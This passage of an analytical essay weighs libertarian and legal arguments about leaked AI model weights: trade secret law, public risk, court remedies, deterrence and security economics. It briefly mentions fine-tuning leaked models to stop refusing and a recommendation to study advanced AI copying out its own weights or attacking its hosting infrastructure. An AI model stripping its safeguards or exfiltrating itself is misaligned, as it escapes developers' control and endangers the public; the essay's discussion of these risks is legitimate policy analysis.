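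But the resemblance is fairly superficial. If there were good evidence that binding downloaders encouraged useful models and did little harm, Bone would have a reason to bind them, whereas Kinsella would still object that the developer was taking control of other people's drives. Bone also asks whether the state should have a separate body of law. Someone could agree that it shouldn't and still think a downloader wrongs the developer, just as a person can wrong a friend by breaking a promise that no court would enforce.

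Relying on contract alone might also leave people less free than Bone and Kinsella expect. Companies use contracts to get around the limits of trade secret law, as Deepa Varadarajan shows in an article that the Written Description post reviews. They make employees promise not to reveal information that isn't really secret, forbid them to join competitors, and sell software on condition that nobody reverse-engineers it. Lemley argues that a single law of trade secrets restrains such claims because it requires the company to prove there was a secret. Without that law, the downloader would be free, but the engineer might be worse off unless courts refused to enforce such terms.

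### Danger to other people

A developer usually trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, and may also run filters on its servers to catch any that get through. Someone with the weights can run the model without the filters and fine-tune it until it stops refusing. Suppose a leaked model, altered in this way, could help a terrorist make a biological weapon. Every libertarian in this dispute accepts that people have rights over their own bodies, and killing them with the weapon would violate those rights. It is less clear whether someone also violates those rights by publishing the weights, which makes the killing slightly more likely.

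Rothbard would probably have denied that creating a risk is enough to violate someone's rights, because he allowed people to use force only against threats that were palpable, immediate and direct. Robert Nozick took risk more seriously in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asked how small a chance of violating somebody's rights is enough to violate them. A ban on all risks would rule out driving, so some threshold seems necessary, perhaps one based on the chance of a harm multiplied by its severity. But stealing a penny violates the owner's rights even though the loss is trivial. Nozick thought it hard for a theory of rights to explain why a small harm violates rights when it is certain, while an equally small *expected* harm does not.

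A numerical example makes the difficulty clearer. Suppose publishing the weights adds a one in 1,000 chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people. If that risk is spread evenly over eight billion people, each person's chance of being killed rises by about one in 800 million. Nobody would change their plans over a risk that small. Yet the expected number of deaths is ten, and few people would say that such an act concerns only the person who does it.

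Nozick considered letting people impose risks as long as they compensated anyone they harmed. He saw that this would not be enough for some acts, because people would still fear having an arm broken, for example, even if they knew they would be fairly compensated. Compensation also cannot reach people who are killed, and the person responsible may be unable to pay it. At $10 million per death, compensation for the attack would come to $100 billion, far more than an engineer with $2 million could pay.

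He added that people may deserve compensation when others forbid them to do something only because it is risky. His example was an epileptic who is barred from driving and so loses an ordinary part of life. A person forbidden to spread a leaked file loses much less.

The case against the leaker is complicated by the fact that a terrorist must choose to misuse the weights before they do harm. Nozick discussed a similar case, in which someone publishes the plans of banks' alarm systems, which does no harm unless somebody else decides to rob a bank. He thought the clearest candidates for prohibition were acts that could have no purpose except to help wrongdoers, and he did not settle what to do about the rest. Publishing weights is less suspicious than publishing alarm plans, since most people who want weights plan to use them to write software or stories. But Nozick also denied that responsibility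 is a fixed quantity, so others can still be responsible even if the terrorist is to blame. An engineer who publishes a model knowing that it can help make weapons can share the blame for what follows.

Each person's share of the responsibility depends on how much they add to the danger. The person who first publishes the weights adds the most, whether they are an employee or an intruder. Someone who removes the model's refusals and reposts it may also add a good deal. Someone who downloads it after thousands of others have, keeps it on one computer and uses it for recipes adds almost nothing. A leaked model that can only generate images does not expose anyone to a biological attack.

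If taking or using secret weights is wrong because it endangers people, it wrongs those people and not the developer, except in so far as the developer's staff share the danger. They are no safer if the developer forgives the leaker, as Mistral more or less did over Miqu, and their complaint is just as strong. If the model is harmless, the public has no complaint, but any complaint the developer had still stands.

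The same reasoning applies to a developer that publishes its own weights. The weights are equally dangerous whether a thief or the company posts them, and the company's permission doesn't replace the consent of the people they endanger. Meta published Llama 2 five months after it began giving researchers the first Llama model, which soon leaked. If the leak violated the public's rights by making dangerous capabilities available to everyone, so did the official release, unless the newer model was safer. A developer may be less reckless than a thief if it tests the model first and finds no serious danger. But if it finds one and publishes anyway, it has less excuse than a thief who ran no tests.

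Owning the weights would not entitle a developer to endanger the public with them, just as owning a car does not entitle someone to drive it through a crowd. The public may even have a complaint against a developer that does not publish a dangerous model but stores it on poorly secured servers, where an intruder could access it.

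## Whether security is the only real protection weights have

A poorly guarded server endangers the public as well as the developer, and better security would help both without the need to settle who can own information. Some people go further and say that security is the only real protection weights have. They may mean that a developer has no right over its weights beyond guarding the file and holding people to their contracts, that no court can undo a leak once copies have spread, or that the law does little to prevent leaks. These claims need different evidence. For instance, a court's failure to recover a file doesn't show that the developer had no right to it.

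### Paying for the walls

Palmer makes the best argument for leaving secrecy to the developer, which is that keeping out people who don't pay is part of the cost of producing any good. A cinema, for example, has to pay for walls. On this view, a developer should budget for locks, guards and monitoring as it does for chips. If it can't earn enough to cover them, it has a bad business, and that is no reason for the public to help.

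This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the law must protect weights because guarding them is expensive. But it doesn't show that the developer has no right to its weights, since householders also pay for their own locks and still own their jewellery. To show that, Palmer needs the separate argument that nobody can own something everyone can use at once.

Cinemas also depend on the law more than the example suggests. Their walls don't have to withstand a sledgehammer, because the police would arrest anyone who used one. A developer's security likewise works partly because breaking in is a crime. The contract-only account keeps the rules against trespass and fraud, so even its supporters give the developer some legal protection in addition to its own security.

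Trade secret law also depends on security, because a developer that takes no reasonable measures to keep its weights secret has no trade secret to defend. Ownership doesn't normally require precautions. If I leave my watch on a bench, it is still mine. According to Lemley, courts have disagreed about the reason for the requirement. Some think precautions show that the secret is valuable enough to be worth a lawsuit, and others think they make it more likely that the defendant got it wrongfully. The cost of training weights is already good evidence of their value, so precautions are more useful as evidence of wrongdoing. An identical file proves that the weights were copied but not how the copy got out, and if the weights were well secured, someone probably took them wrongfully.

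A right can exist even when it is hard to enforce, though. If a pickpocket escapes, the wallet still belongs to the victim. Whether strangers owe the developer anything depends on the arguments about scarcity, ownership and fairness, and the quality of the developer's security cannot settle it.

### What courts can do after a leak

Secrecy is very hard for a court to restore once many people have copies of the weights. Suppose the court orders everyone to delete their copies, and each person independently obeys with a probability of 99 percent. If ten people have copies, the chance that all of them obey is about 90 percent. If 1,000 people have copies, the chance is about one in 23,000, and anyone who keeps a copy can post it again.

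Acting quickly therefore helps the developer more than harsh penalties do. Lemley mentions a Nevada statute that treats information posted online as still secret if the owner gets it removed within a reasonable time. Under such a rule, if a developer persuaded a site to remove its weights after two hours, and six people had already downloaded them, the developer would keep its claims against those six. The rule would help much less if the file were already on BitTorrent.

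But a developer usually wants secrecy to protect its income, and a court may be able to protect some of that income after a leak. Running a 2-terabyte model takes at least eleven chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. Few people have that hardware at home, so most would use the leaked model through a company that rents out chips or sells access, and a court may be able to reach such a company through its offices and bank accounts. Suppose the leak would cost the developer $1 billion, with $800 million lost to companies selling access and $200 million to people running the model themselves. Court orders against the companies could save up to $800 million, even though the weights would never be secret again.

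American courts might refuse to issue those orders, because people who took no part in the misappropriation may generally use a secret that has already become public. That limit on the right is a choice, and a legislature could change it. Copyright, for example, still binds people after ten thousand copies are in circulation. A foreign company beyond the court's reach is a harder problem.

Courts are also slow by the industry's standards. xAI's suit against OpenAI took nine months to reach its final dismissal, and an appeal followed. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By the time a developer wins its case, its rivals may have trained a better model, and an award of money would not restore the developer's lead.

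### Whom the law deters

The law may do more to deter leaks than to remedy them, depending on who is considering one. An engineer with $2 million in savings cannot pay for a $1 billion loss. If a rival offered the engineer $50 million, and the engineer expected a 50 percent chance of being caught and losing both the payment and the savings, the engineer would still gain $24 million on average. The threat of damages would therefore not deter someone who cared only about money. Prison might, although Ding's sentence was less than a year. Most engineers also have careers to protect, and they are easy to find because they work under their own names.

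A publicly traded rival has far more to lose. If it wilfully and maliciously causes the developer a $1 billion loss, an American court can add up to twice the damages, for a total of $3 billion. If the weights are worth $1 billion to the rival, stealing them loses money on average when the chance of having to pay that $3 billion is more than one in three. The rival would also need many of its employees to keep quiet, including some who may later leave on bad terms.

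An anonymous uploader may have little money and expect to stay unidentified. Even a severe legal penalty is not much of a threat to such a person unless the developer's security provides evidence of who leaked the weights. Records of who copied the file can identify the uploader, and a watermark like the one in Mistral's leaked model can show whose copy got out.

A foreign state is almost beyond the reach of a lawsuit. American prosecutors can charge its agents with economic espionage, but agents who stay at home are unlikely to face trial. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere about how to improve AI security. The top priority to emerge was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. Such a strategy would rely on threats between governments,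 with little role for a developer's claim in court.

The same paper recommends studying how advanced AI systems might attack the infrastructure that hosts them. A model that copied out its own weights could not be fined or imprisoned, so the law could only give its developer a reason to contain it.

The claim that the law does little to prevent leaks is fairly convincing for states and for uploaders who leave no trace, but unconvincing for established companies. It is hard to test because nobody records the leaks that people decided against. No theft of a leading model's weights has been confirmed, but this could be because the law prevented thefts, because security was good, or because nobody noticed the thefts that happened.

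### How secure the weights are

In 2024 RAND set out five levels of security for weights, based on the attackers that each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| 4 | The most capable states, in their ordinary operations |
| 5 | The most capable states, when the weights are a top priority |

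*Securing AI Model Weights*, from the security company Irregular, summarises a study that the company's chief executive co-wrote. The study identified 38 ways to attack weights and estimated which kinds of attackers could carry out each. Defences that stop most criminals may therefore still be easy for a spy agency to defeat.

The levels are goals, and developers may be far from reaching the highest. The 2026 *SL5 Standard for AI Security* gives a first version of detailed requirements for level 5. It describes that level only as one that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by attackers whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge.

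Gekker and colleagues conclude that the leading developers face threats from states that no company can deal with alone. They call for public funding for security measures that companies can't justify commercially, and say that someone still needs to design and build tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security services. The paper discloses that Irregular could profit from some of the recommendations, and independent reviewers checked the paper for this reason.

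Anthropic's conduct is evidence that at least one leading developer thought its security needed work. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a passage from Amodei's essay explaining that the company decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Anthropic therefore delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. It wanted mainly to improve the security of the next model's weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developer intends. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. A company that gives up time in a close race is probably sincere about needing better security, although the announcement doesn't reveal how good Anthropic's security was or which attackers worried the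 company.

Weights are more exposed once customers start using a model. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, observe that a model in training changes constantly and stays on a few closely controlled machines, while a finished model may sit unchanged for long periods on many rented machines in other companies' data centres. Hardware that isolates the model from the rest of the machine can protect it, but they report that this slows responses by roughly 10 to 20 percent, so most developers do without it. Their own method makes stolen data harder to reassemble, and they describe its goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy". Much of security works this way, making theft too expensive for most thieves when a developer can't make it impossible.

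Until recently, developers could mostly decide how much security to have. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models, and that most efforts to manage risk remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some practices legal requirements. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders.

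These duties don't depend on whether the developer owns its weights. They exist mainly to protect the public, which limits Palmer's comparison with a cinema. A cinema with thin walls loses its own money, and it may reasonably decide that thicker walls aren't worth the price. When a developer whose model could help someone build a weapon decides how much to spend on security, it is also deciding how much danger other people face.

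Security protects weights better than it protects what the developer's staff know. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that the methods behind a model are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that some can leak in a brief conversation. Weights are a file that a developer can keep in a few places, but to protect know-how, the developer has to rely more on agreements with staff and on the law. Guarding the file also does not stop rivals from distilling the model.

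### The cost of relying on locks

Even if perfect security were possible, it might be wasteful. In *Some Economics of Trade Secret Law*, Friedman, Landes and Posner (1991) argue that the law forbids the most costly ways of obtaining secrets, and that these are costly mainly because of the defences they provoke. If courts refused to enforce promises of secrecy, for example, an employer might split a job among several people so that none of them knew much. In the du Pont case, the spies paid for an aeroplane and the company would have had to pay for a roof, and neither expense would have produced more methanol.

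They set out the firm's problem in a formula. Let *p* be the chance of losing the secret through theft or a similar wrong, *q* the chance of losing it by accident or reverse engineering, and *L* the loss if it gets out. The firm spends *x* on preventing theft and *y* on preventing the other kinds of loss. It tries to make this total as small as possible:

[1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)]*L* + *x* + *y*

The part in square brackets is the chance that the secret gets out, whether by theft or by other means. Spending more on *x* reduces *p*, but this is worth less when *q* is high, because the firm may lose the secret anyway. If the secret is worth $1 billion and can't be lost any other way, cutting the chance of theft from 5 percent to 1 percent is worth $40 million. If the chance of losing it by other means is 50 percent, the same cut is worth only $20 million. A developer that expects rivals to distil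 its model successfully may therefore have less commercial reason to guard the file, even though a leak would be just as dangerous to the public.

Legal protection reduces *p* by deterring some thieves, which lets the firm spend less on security. The table gives an example with invented figures for a developer that would lose $1 billion from a leak and can buy either basic or strong security. For simplicity, it leaves out accidents and reverse engineering.

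| Security and law | Yearly cost of security | Yearly chance of a leak | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no legal protection | $20 million | 10% | $100 million | $120 million |
| Strong, no legal protection | $100 million | 1% | $10 million | $110 million |
| Basic, with trade secret law | $20 million | 4% | $40 million | $60 million |
| Strong, with trade secret law | $100 million | 0.5% | $5 million | $105 million |

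Without the law, the developer buys strong security, and its total cost is $110 million a year. With the law, it buys basic security and saves $50 million, but leaks are four times as likely. This tradeoff is sensible if the developer bears all the harm. If each leak also does more than about $1.3 billion of expected harm to other people, it would be better to keep the law and require the developer to buy strong security too. The economic case for legal protection is therefore compatible with laws that require developers to secure dangerous weights, and legal protection may even make such laws more necessary.

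In the table, the developer's whole loss also counts as a loss to society. Friedman and colleagues avoid this assumption. They point out that competitors can use a leaked secret productively and that customers benefit, which offsets part of the owner's loss. They weigh these gains against the weaker incentive to invent, and admit that their analysis is tentative. Besen and Raskind (1991), in their introduction to the same issue of the journal, were less confident that intellectual property law is efficient and wanted more evidence.

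Lemley offers some evidence that firms overspend on secrecy when the law is weak. He cites a study of companies in Mexico and Brazil that put up walls, hired armed guards and avoided giving work to outside firms that could have done it better. He also notes that medieval guilds severely restricted their members' movements to keep their methods secret. These examples show that guarding secrets can be wasteful, but they don't isolate the effect of trade secret law. The companies in Mexico and Brazil often couldn't rely on the courts at all, so they may also have lacked dependable protection against burglary and breach of contract.

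He also cites American cereal makers, who design new cereals in their own machine shops to gain a few months' lead over competitors. That example may even count against him, because an unreleased recipe can be a trade secret and the companies guard it closely anyway.

One of Lemley's reasons for preferring law to security measures applies less to weights than to most secrets. He argues that a firm has to pay to secure every secret but pays for a lawsuit only when somebody takes one. He concedes in a note that a single security measure may be cheaper if it protects many secrets at once. A developer has only a few sets of valuable weights, and one well-guarded data centre could hold all of them. But Lemley replies that such measures help less once a firm has to share its secrets, as it usually must to make money from them.

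Developers often don't have to share their weights to sell the use of a model. Lemley describes a problem raised by the economist Kenneth Arrow, that an inventor can't sell a secret idea without first revealing it to the buyer, who then has no need to pay. This problem hardly arises when a buyer can test a model by asking it questions, without seeing the weights. It is more serious when a customer wants to run the model on its own machines, as with the early-access customer whose employee leaked Miqu. Trade secret law could have given Mistral a claim against that employee even without a contract between them, and a developer with that protection can more safely trust customers whose employees it doesn't know.

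### Whether savings justify binding strangers

A libertarian can accept these sums and still deny that they justify binding anyone who didn't agree to keep the secret. I could save money on curtains if the law forbade everyone to look at my house, but that doesn't give me a right to make my neighbours look away. Trade secret law likewise saves the developer money by shifting some of the burden of secrecy to taxpayers, who pay for courts and police, and to downloaders, who lose the use of the file.

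Kinsella can also object that most of the saving doesn't require a right against everyone. In the table, trade secret law reduces the chance of a leak under basic security from 10 percent to 4 percent. Suppose that ordinary contracts and the rules against trespass, fraud and helping others commit wrongs would reduce it to 4.5 percent without trade secret law. The developer's total would then be $65 million, and trade secret law, including its power over downloaders, would save only $5 million more. The true figure could be larger, but anyone who defends binding downloaders on economic grounds has to estimate this extra saving, not the whole $50 million.

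Banning the use of leaked weights probably deters little theft where downloaders pay nothing. An engineer who publishes weights out of conviction will care little whether hobbyists may lawfully run them. A ban could deter more theft where companies would pay for stolen weights without asking where they came from. If they can't lawfully use the weights, they will offer less for them, and fewer people will steal to supply them. This is the usual reason for punishing people who buy stolen watches, and it supports a rule against businesses that knowingly profit from leaked weights much better than a rule against everybody who has a copy.

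Friedman and colleagues also suggest justifying the law by asking what firms would have agreed to before they knew which secrets they would hold. Every firm wants to protect its own information and learn from other people's, so they might all agree to forbid theft and allow reverse engineering. That seems plausible for developers and their rivals. But a hobbyist who will never have a valuable secret gives something up under this agreement and may get nothing in return except, perhaps, better models. A libertarian would add that nobody agreed to it. Even Kinsella uses imaginary bargains only to fill gaps in agreements that people really made.

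Someone who isn't a libertarian might answer that a useful rule can create rights once a society has adopted it. Nobody has a natural right that other people drive on the left, but where that is the rule, a driver who knowingly ignores it can wrong the people who rely on it. If binding downloaders made it easier to develop and share good models, without much burden on anyone else, a developer could say that it had relied on the rule in the same way. But keeping to the left protects every driver, including those who would rather drive on the right, whereas the rule about weights mainly protects developers. A downloader would owe the developer obedience to it only if there were much better evidence than anyone has yet produced that the rule benefits the people it binds.
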